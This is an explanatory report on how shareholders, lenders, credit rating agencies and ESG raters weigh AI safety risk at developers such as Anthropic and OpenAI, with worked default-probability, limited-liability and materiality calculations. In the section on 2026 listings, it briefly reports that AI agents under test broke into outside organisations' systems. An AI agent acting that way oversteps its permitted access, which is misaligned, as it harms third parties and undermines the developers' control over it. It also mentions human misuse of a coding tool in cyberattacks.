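# How investors and rating agencies assess AI safety risk at AI developers

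## What investors and rating agencies assess, and what they count as material

Investors and rating agencies assess a company to decide what its shares are worth, how likely it is to repay its debts and how well it manages its risks. They now assess AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which train advanced general-purpose AI models. These companies face ordinary business risks such as competition and debt, as well as AI safety risk, the risk that a model causes serious harm through misuse, loss of control or unintended action.

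Before 2026, public investors were exposed to AI safety risk mainly through large, diversified companies such as Google and Meta, which earn most of their revenue from advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had raised their money privately. In 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought xAI, both sold shares to the public. Anthropic warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Shareholders and lenders have to decide how much such a warning should affect a price, a rating or a vote.

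### Who judges AI developers

| Who judges | What they produce | Who pays | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders and their analysts | Valuations, decisions to buy or sell, votes | Fund clients and brokers' customers | Fund managers, individual investors |
| Lenders: banks, bond funds, private credit firms | Interest rates, demands for collateral, loan conditions | The lenders themselves | The lenders themselves |
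| Credit rating agencies: Moody's, S&P, Fitch, KBRA | Opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay | Mostly the borrower | Bond funds, insurers, banks, regulators |
| ESG raters: MSCI, Sustainalytics, ISS | Scores for environmental, social and governance risk | Mostly investors, by subscription | Fund managers, index providers |
| Proxy advisers: ISS, Glass Lewis | Recommendations on how to vote at shareholder meetings | Mostly large investors | Funds that hold shares in many companies |

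Shareholders keep whatever remains after a company has paid its debts, so they gain from growth and can lose everything they put in. Many never judge the company, because index funds buy whatever their index contains. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Intropic that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares Anthropic offered by the end of 2026.

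A lender gets back at most its money with interest, so it cares less about how large the company might become than about what could stop the payments.

The borrower usually pays for its own credit rating, which gives the agency a reason to please it. But an agency whose ratings prove too generous loses the trust of the people who use them. Semafor's *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that bankers for two AI developers were pressing the agencies for quick investment-grade ratings in September 2026. The week before, S&P analysts had complained that financings in the sector were growing "more complicated and less transparent".

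ESG raters mostly sell to investors, so they depend less on the companies they score. ISS has its own conflict of interest, because it advises investors on votes while a sister business sells governance advice to companies. Proxy advisers also have little leverage at the newly listed developers. A recommendation to vote against management can embarrass Anthropic or SpaceX, but it cannot defeat the people in control. At Anthropic, a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At SpaceX, Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026).

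### Credit ratings and ESG ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. S&P, Fitch and KBRA use nearly the same letter grades, and Moody's uses its own.

| S&P, Fitch, KBRA | Moody's | Capacity to repay |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | Aaa | Extremely strong |
| AA | Aa | Very strong |
| A | A | Strong |
| BBB | Baa | Adequate; BBB- (Baa3) is the lowest investment grade |
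| BB | Ba | Uncertain in bad conditions; BB+ (Ba1) is the highest speculative grade |
| B | B | Able to pay for now, but vulnerable |
| CCC, CC, C | Caa, Ca | Default possible, or close |
| D | C | In default |

Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters into smaller steps, called notches, and Moody's uses the numbers 1 to 3 instead. BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, is only one notch above BB+, the highest speculative-grade rating. The difference in the chance of default is modest, but the consequences are much larger because many funds' rules treat the two grades differently. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* explains that pension funds and insurers often cannot buy speculative-grade bonds, or "junk". Funds that track an investment-grade index have to sell a bond once it drops out of the index. A borrower rated BBB- can sell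 bonds in an $8.6 trillion US market, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk, according to figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*.

Which agency gives the rating also matters. Bloomberg's main index of US corporate bonds uses the middle rating of Moody's, S&P and Fitch, so a rating from KBRA alone, such as the BB+ it gave Anthropic in June 2026, does not determine whether a bond qualifies for the index.

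Banks also use the investment-grade threshold in private loans. In September 2026 a group led by Morgan Stanley gave Anthropic a $15 billion revolving credit facility, a loan that the company can draw, repay and draw again. The banks will release the loan's guarantees and collateral if at least two of the three largest agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, as The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports. The interest margin ranges from 0.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate for a company rated A to 1.25 points for one rated BBB-, a difference of $75 million a year if Anthropic borrows the full $15 billion.

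An ESG rating is a score for a company's exposure to environmental, social and governance risks and its management of them. MSCI's *ESG Ratings* describes a scale from AAA to CCC, which resembles a credit scale but doesn't measure creditworthiness, so a company with the top grade could still be a poor borrower. MSCI grades each company against its industry peers, so the top grade marks a leader within an industry, however risky that industry is. Morningstar's Sustainalytics gives a number, and a lower number means less unmanaged risk. Few regulations depend on either score. Funds that market themselves as sustainable mostly choose their own minimum rating.

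### Financial, impact and double materiality

Analysts need a test to decide which matters are too small or too remote to include. Under financial materiality, a matter counts if it could affect the company's value or an investor's decision. US securities law uses a similar test, and courts weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. Under impact materiality, a matter counts if the company's effect on people or the environment is significant, even if it doesn't affect the company financially. Under double materiality, a matter counts if it passes either test. The European Union adopted double materiality for sustainability reports, while the International Sustainability Standards Board kept to the financial test.

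An outsider could use a model to find a weakness in a hospital's network and write code that locks its computers. Staff could then lose access to patient records, surgeons could have to postpone operations, and some patients could suffer lasting injury. Outsiders have already misused models in cyberattacks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes a September 2025 case that Anthropic reported, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding tool against roughly 30 targets and got into a few of them.

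An analyst using the financial test adds up what the attack costs the developer. Suppose the developer settles with the hospital for $50 million, an invented figure. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal. At that rate, it would take in $50 million in less than seven hours, so the analyst could reasonably call the settlement immaterial. The attack would become financially material if it led to something bigger, such as a new law, the loss of many hospital customers, or proof that the same safeguard fails everywhere. If nobody ever traces the attack to the model, the developer may bear no cost.

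Under the impact test, the analyst considers how many patients the attack harmed, how badly, and whether the harm can be remedied. Whether the hospital sues does not affect the result. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people other than the company and its investors. A developer reporting under double materiality would have to include the attack because of the harm to patients, even if the settlement was trivial.

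The tests also differ on tail risks, which are unlikely events that would cause very large losses. An analyst who multiplies a huge loss by a tiny probability can get a small expected loss. For possible harm to human rights, the EU's first reporting standards, from 2023, instead gave severity precedence over likelihood, so a company could not leave such a harm out of its report merely because it was improbable.

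MSCI aims for its ESG ratings to measure a company's resilience to "long-term, financially relevant ESG risks", and they mostly do not measure its impact on the world. Credit agencies consider a narrower set of risks because they are concerned only with repayment. A scandal that cuts the share price by a tenth matters to every shareholder but may not affect the bonds. The hospital attack could therefore harm patients gravely while having little effect on shareholders and none on the credit rating.

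### How a safety failure becomes a cost to the developer

The most direct route is liability. In the hospital example, the patients, the insurer or the hospital itself could sue, and courts have not settled how to divide the blame among the attacker, a hospital with weak defences and the developer. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors it could be sued over harm from its models. Anthropic also said that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An uninsured loss falls first on shareholders, then on lenders once the shareholders' money is gone.

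Regulation can cost a developer more than a lawsuit, since a government can restrict a product across a whole country at once. It can also affect developers that have done nothing wrong. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An analyst who studies only one developer's safeguards will therefore miss the risk that its rivals create.

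Customers may leave after an incident, and how much this hurts a developer depends on its other financial commitments. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. The Tech Portal reported that in November 2026 Anthropic had $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, a little over four times its third-quarter revenue. It also had a large reserve, with $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. But it would still owe its fixed costs if customers lost trust and sales fell, and a long enough decline could become a problem for lenders.

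Delays and security work cost money too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. He also said no incident had prompted the decision, so the episode gives an idea of what prevention costs. A delay after a real failure could last longer, and the company would not choose its timing.

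A developer can also lose staff, and Anthropic lists retaining key people among its risks. Its own history shows how much departures can hurt a developer. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it would not develop AI safely. They then built OpenAI's closest competitor.

Bond investors can know about all these routes and still give them little weight. Tony Trzcinka, a portfolio manager at Impax Asset Management, told reporters that Anthropic's rating would depend on its spending commitments, its short operating history and its circular dealings with suppliers. He did not mention a safety failure, though one could make the spending commitments harder to meet.

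### The listings and incidents of 2026

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. SpaceX, which includes xAI, reached the market first and began trading on 12 June after raising about $75 billion.

During the summer, it emerged that AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organisations (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). OpenAI paused parts of its model training in August and again in September.

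Anthropic published its filing on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales to other companies. Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, WGCU reported. The offer price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or about $1.5 trillion including all the shares it might still have to issue. By the following Tuesday the price had fallen to $81.90, below the offer price.

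OpenAI was still private at the start of December. It had filed for a listing in June and hoped to complete it within the year. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that it now plans to list in the first half of 2027. In September it sought $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and had not closed the round. It also plans to borrow, and does not yet have a credit rating from any of the main agencies.

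## Theory: how a rare, severe harm affects bonds, shares and whole portfolios

The banks and funds that lend to OpenAI and Anthropic have no past AI catastrophes to estimate the odds from, but they can still calculate what a given chance of catastrophe would cost them. That cost differs greatly between investors who hold a developer's bonds, those who hold its shares and those whose portfolios span the whole economy.

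### What a small yearly risk does to a bond

Lenders begin with the expected credit loss, the average amount they would lose if they could make the same loan many times over:

Expected credit loss = amount lent × probability of default × loss given default

Loss given default is the share of the money that the lender never gets back. It can vary widely between lenders to the same company. *Attempting to quantify the risk of bonds with credit ratings* (Sheridan, 2026) describes AxsessToday, an Australian company that defaulted in 2018. Investors in its secured bonds, which had a claim on particular assets, recovered all their capital. Investors in its unsecured bonds recovered about 34%, so their loss given default was about 66%.

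Suppose an AI developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an incident that ruins it. This figure is invented, since nobody has measured the real one. On a $15 billion loan, the expected loss is $75 million a year if the lenders recover nothing and $49.5 million if they recover 34%. The $75 million happens to match the extra interest Anthropic would pay on its credit line with a BBB- rating instead of an A.

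Most lenders would want to be paid more than the expected loss. An incident bad enough to ruin a large developer could also hurt its suppliers, its customers and other borrowers, so the lender would probably lose money elsewhere at the same time. Investors generally charge extra for the risk of losses that arrive in bad times.

Over ten years the risk adds up. The company has a 99.5% chance of getting through each year, so its chance of getting through all ten is 0.995 multiplied by itself ten times, or 95.1%. The chance of a ruinous incident at some point in the decade is the remainder:

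1 − 0.995^10 ≈ 4.9%

S&P Global's *2024 Annual Global Corporate Default and Rating Transition Study* (2025) gives the share of companies in each rating grade that later defaulted, based on records from 1981 to 2024.

| Grade, or risk | Default within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05% | 0.39% | 1.13% |
| BBB | 0.13% | 1.09% | 2.50% |
| BBB- (lowest investment grade) | 0.21% | 2.40% | 4.50% |
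| Incident risk of 0.5% a year, alone | 0.50% | 2.48% | 4.89% |
| BB+ (highest speculative grade) | 0.27% | 2.90% | 5.51% |
| BB | 0.44% | 5.05% | 9.33% |
| B | 2.69% | 14.69% | 21.04% |

Over ten years, the assumed incident risk falls between the default rates for BBB- and BB+, on the border between investment grade and junk. Over one year it looks worse, slightly above the default rate for BB. This is because the assumed incident risk is as high in the first year as in the tenth, while few companies with a decent rating default early and more do later as some weaken.

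S&P has since added 2025 to its records. Sheridan gives the updated five-year default rate for BBB- as 2.31%, and the incident risk is still slightly above that. But the equivalent rate in 2019 was 3.44%, which would have made the same risk look like investment grade. The choice of historical years can therefore change whether a risk this close to the threshold counts as investment grade.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else can make the company default. Suppose instead that it would otherwise default as often as an A-rated company, 1.13% of the time over ten years. If the incident risk is independent of its other risks, its total chance of default is 1 − (0.9887 × 0.9511), or about 6.0%, which is worse than the historical rate for BB+. For a company that starts at BBB-, the total is 9.2%, about the historical rate for BB. The same risk therefore lowers the stronger company's rating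 by about five notches and the weaker one's by about two. Agencies do not set ratings this way, but the calculation gives an idea of how much a risk of this size could matter.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a developer that is short of cash might cut its safety testing, so financial trouble and incidents would tend to occur together. A company can fail only once, so this overlap would lower the total. For the company that starts at BBB-, the total could range from 4.9%, if every ordinary failure coincided with an incident, to 9.4%, if none did. Smaller incidents would raise the total. One that drives away customers without ruining the developer could still lead to a default two years later, which is not counted in the 0.5%.

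The assumption of no recovery also matters, because lenders often get much of their money back after what S&P counts as a default. S&P includes missed interest payments and distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept worse terms. If lenders lost 66% in an ordinary default, as AxsessToday's unsecured bondholders did, the ten-year expected loss would be 3.6% on a BB+ bond and 6.2% on a BB bond. A 4.9% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 4.9%, which falls between the two, so by this measure the risk is clearly junk grade. Expected recovery can affect ratings too, since S&P Global Ratings (2025) explains that its rating of a particular bond may take account of likely recovery as well as the risk of default.

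### Limited liability and the people who bear the rest

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If the company owes its victims more than it has, the victims cannot collect the difference from the shareholders. This rule, limited liability, lets strangers invest in a business they do not control. It also means that a share price need not reflect most of the damage from a very large disaster.

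If a developer worth $1 trillion, with no debt, has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $20 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $100 billion a year. The shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so their expected loss is at most $5 billion a year. Other people bear the rest of the expected harm, at least $95 billion a year.

| Harm if the incident happens | Expected harm per year | Shareholders' expected loss, at most | Left to others, at least |
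|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $0 |
| $20 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion | $95 billion |
| $100 trillion | $500 billion | $5 billion | $495 billion |

Once the harm exceeds the value of the company, a worse disaster costs shareholders nothing extra. An analyst who values the shares correctly will therefore treat a $1 trillion disaster and a $100 trillion disaster the same.

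Limited liability also changes which precautions shareholders have a financial reason to fund. Suppose the developer could remove the $20 trillion risk by spending $10 billion a year on safety. Society would avoid $100 billion of expected harm, ten times the cost. The shareholders would pay $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $5 billion, so on purely financial grounds they should refuse. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, in which a company has too little reason to prevent harm it could never pay for.

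Victims would recover much less than the shareholders' $1 trillion. Most of a developer's market value comes from the future profits that investors expect, and they would stop expecting those profits after a ruinous incident. Only the developer's actual assets would be left to pay claims. Anthropic's September 2026 reserves and the proceeds of its share sale total about $240 billion. If it still had all of that money and owed $20 trillion in damages, victims would receive 1.2 cents for each dollar they were owed.

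In a US bankruptcy, injured people generally rank equally with bondholders who have no collateral, so a $20 trillion damages claim would leave those bondholders with about 1.2 cents on the dollar as well. The assumption of no recovery is therefore nearly right for unsecured lenders. Lenders with collateral are repaid from it first. The banks behind Anthropic's credit line would lose that priority once investment-grade ratings released their collateral, and would then have to share with the victims.

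The remaining cost would fall mainly on the people harmed. Some would have health, life or property insurance, and their insurers would pay. Governments would pay for emergency relief and would lose tax revenue. Unlike bondholders, who receive interest for bearing the risk, none of these parties agreed to a price for it.

### What insurance exclusions do to the sum

Liability insurance shifts part of the cost of harm from a developer to its insurer, up to the policy limit. Until recently, many business policies did not mention AI, so they did not explicitly exclude it. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI system, and a technology company's errors-and-omissions policy might pay for harm from faulty software. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are now replacing this implicit cover with explicit terms, most of them exclusions.

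The main change came in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, form CG 40 47, applies to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses for injury to other people and damage to their property. The forms define generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code, according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would include every product built on a large language model.

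Insurers can choose whether to use the forms. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them. However, Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that cyber, property and errors-and-omissions policies may still pay for some AI losses, and that directors' insurance may apply if investors sue a company for overstating what its AI can do.

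The exclusions hardly matter for the $20 trillion disaster, because even a generous hypothetical policy limit of $10 billion would cover only 0.05% of the harm. They matter more for losses that a developer could survive. A developer with a 1% yearly chance of facing a $2 billion claim has an expected cost of $20 million a year. Full insurance moves that cost to the insurer, which charges a premium for it. If the policy excludes the claim, shareholders bear the cost, and a large enough run of claims could use up cash that lenders were counting on. Victims receive the same compensation either way, as long as the developer can pay.

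Investors in an AI developer may notice an insurance exclusion for AI when the insured business is one of the developer's customers. Suppose a small clinic uses a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice. If the clinic's general liability policy excludes generative AI, the clinic has to pay the patient itself. It then has a strong reason to sue the developer, and a lawsuit would add to the developer's costs. If the clinic goes bankrupt first and the patient cannot prove a case against the developer, the patient bears the loss.

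Exclusions also deprive investors of information. An insurer that covers a risk must price it, and can demand better safeguards before agreeing to cover it. Shareholders could learn something if the premium doubled after a safety test. When the insurer declines the risk, nobody outside the company has money at stake on an estimate of how likely a claim is.

### Disasters that markets survive, and extinction

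All of these calculations assume that people survive to collect what they are owed. After a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent, courts would still hear claims, governments would still pay interest on their bonds, and investors would still care which companies had failed. If AI killed everyone, there would be no claims or creditors. The two kinds of harm therefore need different calculations, though companies and newspapers often mention them together.

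Senior staff at Anthropic take the risk of human extinction from AI seriously. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company and accused AI developers of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes him as writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) mentions estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more.

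Hubinger's 10% is his estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, whichever company builds it, so it applies just as much to any other company's bonds as to Anthropic's. Treating it as Anthropic's default probability, which would put the company slightly below BB in S&P's records, would be a mistake. It leaves out all the ordinary causes of default, such as a price war or a lawsuit. It is also one expert's judgment about systems that do not exist yet, whereas S&P's 9.33% for BB comes from counting what happened to real borrowers over more than four decades. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that help to build their successors, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. GDN Online notes that he did not explain how extinction would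 happen.

The risk of extinction doesn't necessarily make a developer's bonds look riskier than a government's. Investors measure a corporate bond's risk by its credit spread, the extra yield it pays over a government bond of the same length. Suppose a one-year government bond yields 4% and a developer has a 0.5% chance of defaulting and repaying nothing. To give the same average return, the developer's bond has to yield 1.04 ÷ 0.995 − 1, or 4.52%, so the spread is 0.52 percentage points.

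Suppose there is also a 1% yearly chance of extinction, roughly equivalent to Hubinger's 10% over a decade, in which case neither bond would pay anything. If investors demanded compensation for this risk, the government bond would have to yield 5.05% and the developer's bond 5.58%. Both yields would be about a percentage point higher than before, but the spread would be almost unchanged at 0.53 points because the extinction risk affects both bonds equally.

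It is less clear whether investors would demand compensation for the risk of extinction, because money would be useless afterwards. People who expected to die soon might save less and spend more, which would raise interest rates for all borrowers. Economists have looked for this effect in market data. Comparing one borrower's rate with another's would not reveal it, because it would affect both.

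Share prices work in much the same way. Suppose investors discount a company's profits at 8% a year and expect them to grow by 3% a year forever. The shares are then worth about 20 times annual profit. If investors add 1.05 percentage points to the discount rate for the yearly chance of extinction, the shares are worth about 16.5 times profit, or 17% less. Investors would have to make the same adjustment for any other company, such as a railway, so they could not escape the loss by selling Anthropic shares and buying something else.

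Fear of extinction can still widen a developer's spread, because governments may act on that fear. City AM reported that, after Hubinger's post, the British politician Darren Jones called for a multinational treaty on the development of superintelligence. A treaty that stopped a developer from selling its next model would cut its revenue while government bonds continued to pay. Even lenders who dismiss the extinction estimate as speculation therefore have a reason to watch how governments react to it.

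### The legal test: Basic v. Levinson

US securities law has its own way of dealing with uncertain events, which goes back to a merger dispute. Basic Inc. publicly denied that it was negotiating a merger and later announced one with Combustion Engineering. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)* explains that investors who had sold their shares between the first denial and the announcement sued because they believed the denials had kept the price down. The Supreme Court had to decide when merger talks that might fail were important enough to be material.

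The Court adopted a test from an earlier appeals court decision, SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur. Judges must balance how likely the event seems against how large it would be, taking into account everything the company does (reprinted in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong). NYU Law describes this as multiplying probability by magnitude, but the Court's word, "balancing", leaves more room for judgment.

The test works well for a merger. If a share trades at $30 and a buyer might pay $45, a 30% chance of a deal is worth $4.50 a share, or 15% of the price, which few investors would call trivial. Both numbers can also be estimated from evidence. To judge the probability, the Court said, judges could look for signs of serious interest in board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and negotiations.

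With an AI catastrophe, both the probability and the magnitude are less certain. If the possible harm has no upper limit, multiplying it by even a one-in-a-billion chance gives an unlimited result, so every imaginable disaster becomes material. A company would have to warn investors about all of them, and the warnings would no longer help anyone choose between investments. Limited liability avoids this problem because the test concerns what matters to investors in a particular company, and they can lose only the value of their shares. For shareholders in the $1 trillion developer, the magnitude is therefore capped at $1 trillion, whether the incident costs the world $20 trillion or far more.

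A sceptic might put the chance of a ruinous incident at one in 100,000 a year, which gives the $1 trillion developer an expected annual loss of $10 million, far too little to affect anyone's decision. At 0.5% the expected loss is $5 billion, and at 1% it is $10 billion. The legal answer depends almost entirely on whose estimate a court accepts, and the court has no record of past cases to help it choose.

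A court would probably look for evidence inside the company, as the justices did with mergers. The equivalent of a board resolution might be a failed safety test, a log of an AI agent breaking into another organisation's systems, or minutes in which directors discussed stopping a training run. A researcher's post on social media is weaker evidence, but it should still count when the researcher runs the relevant department and has seen models that the public has not. Critics reply that AI companies exaggerate the dangers to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would suit them. Axios reports this accusation without endorsing it.

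*The Two Faces of Materiality* (2013), a law review article, argues that a fact can be material even if only some reasonable investors would react to it. The fact does not have to change what they decide, but "it must matter somehow". On this view, a developer could not leave out evidence of a serious safety failure just because many shareholders would not care about it.

Extinction fits the test badly, even if everyone accepts Hubinger's estimate. A 10% chance of dying within a decade matters enormously to a person, but it may have very little effect on their choice between Anthropic's shares and any other investment, since no investment would survive and no shareholder would be left to sue. The estimate is easier to connect with an investment decision when it points to a survivable event, such as a treaty, a forced pause or the loss of staff who no longer want to build the technology.

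Under the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Basic v Levinson* (1988), the test depends on the facts of each case, so companies cannot know in advance which risks count as material. An unnecessary warning adds only a paragraph to a share offering document, but leaving out a necessary one can lead to years of litigation. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to mention a possible catastrophe without estimating its probability.

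### Investors who own a piece of everything

The shareholders who refused to spend $10 billion on safety considered only their shares in the developer. Many large investors own much more. A big pension fund may hold shares in thousands of companies, along with bonds and property in many countries. If the developer harms the rest of the economy, such a "universal owner" can also lose money on its other holdings.

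Suppose a fund owns 0.5% of the $1 trillion developer and 0.5% of all other listed companies, which are worth $100 trillion together. Half of the $20 trillion disaster falls on those other companies. If the disaster happens, the fund loses its $5 billion stake in the developer and $50 billion on its other shares. At an annual probability of 0.5%, its expected loss is $275 million a year, of which only $25 million comes from the developer's shares.

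The fund's share of the $10 billion safety bill would be $50 million a year. The precaution would save the fund $275 million, so it should want the developer to pay for it. A shareholder who owned shares only in the developer should vote against it. Diversification can therefore bring an investor's interests closer to the public's, but the fund still has no financial reason to count the $10 trillion of harm that falls on people and property outside its portfolio.

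Free riding weakens this argument. Suppose a campaign for the precaution would cost the fund $20 million and raise the chance of success by five percentage points. Success would be worth $225 million a year to the fund, so the campaign's expected benefit in the first year is about $11 million, and a fund that considered only that year would not run it. Success would be worth $45 billion a year to all the owners of these companies together, which makes the campaign's expected first-year benefit to them about $2.25 billion. Each fund would prefer that another paid for it. They could share the cost, but large shareholders who jointly press competing companies to slow down may face problems under competition law. The founders of Anthropic and SpaceX could also outvote all the other shareholders in their companies.

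Trustees also face legal limits. They generally have to act in the financial interest of their own beneficiaries, and must be able to defend the claim that a costly campaign at one company will pay off elsewhere. An asset manager has a harder problem, because it runs many funds for different clients. A technology fund that holds mostly AI shares would lose from a precaution that helped the same manager's global fund, and the manager is not allowed to sacrifice one client for another. The developer's directors owe their duties to the company, so a director who cut profits to protect shareholders' investments in airlines and banks would have trouble justifying it unless the company's charter gave the board a wider purpose.

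Investment managers' short time horizons weaken the argument further. Pension funds have obligations lasting decades, but the people who choose their investments often have to show results within a few years. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, a manager who stays in the job for four years has a 98% chance of not seeing the disaster, while the cost of caution would appear in every annual report. A manager whose bonus depends on beating an index has even less reason to care, because a disaster that hits the whole market also pulls down the index.

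The hardest objection for a universal owner to answer is that the same broad portfolio that suffers in a disaster also gains if AI makes other companies more productive. Suppose AI adds 0.5% a year, or $500 billion, to the value of the other companies. The fund would gain $2.5 billion a year, about nine times its expected loss from the disaster. If the safety measures slowed these gains by a tenth, the fund would give up $250 million a year and also pay $50 million as its share of the measures' cost. The total of $300 million is slightly more than the $275 million it would save. A universal owner with these figures should support safety work that does not affect deployment and oppose work that delays it by much. If the yearly risk of disaster were 1% instead of 0.5%, it should accept the delay.

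## How credit rating methods treat rare events, and what happened in past disasters

Analysts at S&P, Moody's, Fitch and KBRA include a risk in a rating only if they can see it clearly enough, so they usually leave out an accident that could happen next year, in thirty years or never. If they worked only from historical default rates, a 0.5% yearly risk of ruin would put a company near the border between investment grade and junk.

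The agencies' rules for ESG factors cover most safety failures. The agencies classify a product that injures the public as a social risk and a board that ignores warnings as a governance risk. These rules are separate from the ESG ratings that MSCI and Sustainalytics sell.

### S&P: visibility and certainty

S&P Global Ratings applies its *Environmental, Social, And Governance Principles In Credit Ratings* (2021) to every borrower it rates. S&P includes an ESG factor in a rating only if the factor could materially affect the borrower's creditworthiness and S&P has "sufficient visibility and certainty" to include it. Visibility here means S&P's ability to assess how likely something is or how much it would cost.

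If an event is plausible but S&P has no view on its timing or likelihood, it normally keeps watching and makes no specific assumption. S&P gives the example of a carbon tax, which it can include in its financial forecast if a company has to pay the tax and cannot pass the cost on to customers. It leaves out a tax that a future government might adopt, and the damage from a future storm, because it cannot tell when either will come or what it will cost. It treats drastic changes in technology the same way.

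Making no assumption about a catastrophe has the same effect on a forecast as assuming it is impossible. Revenue and debt payments are the same in both cases, so the 0.5% risk counts as zero. S&P sets no minimum probability for including a risk in its forecast. It may leave out a 5% risk that it cannot estimate, even though it includes a small cost that it can.

S&P has no fixed time horizon either. It forecasts as far ahead as it has a reasonably clear view. Its analysts can use their judgment to account for risks they see beyond the forecast, for example by giving the whole industry a worse risk assessment or by marking down one company's competitive position.

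An AI developer's rating could therefore fall by a notch over safety even if S&P forecast no catastrophe. S&P's examples of governance problems include a history of legal or regulatory infractions beyond an isolated episode. A developer would fit that description if its AI agents kept breaking into other organisations' systems and regulators kept penalising it. A new AI law could also affect the rating once S&P believed it would take effect. The treaty on superintelligence that Darren Jones called for would probably not affect the rating while it was only a proposal.

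Precautions can protect a rating. S&P accepts that insurance can partly or fully offset a risk, so if an insurer excludes AI, the developer loses one argument for a higher rating. Many ratings also have some headroom, so the company's finances can weaken a little before S&P cuts the rating. A developer with a large cash reserve could have a costly incident and keep its rating.

For two years S&P published ESG scores next to its credit ratings. It dropped them in August 2023 after investors found them confusing, according to The Star's *S&P drops ESG scores from ratings after investor confusion* (2023). S&P went back to describing ESG factors in words. The change did not affect the principles, and S&P Global Ratings' *How do we incorporate ESG into our credit ratings?* still requires a factor to be "sufficiently visible". Financial Advisor's *S&P Decision to Ax ESG Scores From Bond Ratings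 Splits Market* reports that Moody's and Fitch said they would keep their own scores.

### Moody's: two kinds of score

Moody's gives a company three issuer profile scores, for its environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. Each runs from 1 (positive) to 5 (very highly negative), and analysts use them as inputs to the credit rating. A separate credit impact score describes how much ESG issues have affected the resulting rating. *General Principles for Assessing Environmental, Social and Governance Risks Methodology* (2021) describes the system. Moody's has since withdrawn that edition, but its *Credit ratings* page still describes both kinds of score.

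A company can have a very poor social score and a high credit rating if it has plenty of cash and little debt. Moody's also includes risks in its profile scores that may take decades to unfold, whereas nearer risks generally have a more direct effect on the credit rating. An AI developer's social score could therefore worsen years before its credit rating did.

Moody's calls an unlikely but severe risk an event risk. It acknowledges that a natural disaster or major operating accident can "overwhelm even an entity with a strong balance sheet". But Moody's says such risks rarely cause it to change ratings across a sector, because a severe event is so unlikely at any one company. A sector with frequent but milder environmental accidents may get lower ratings.

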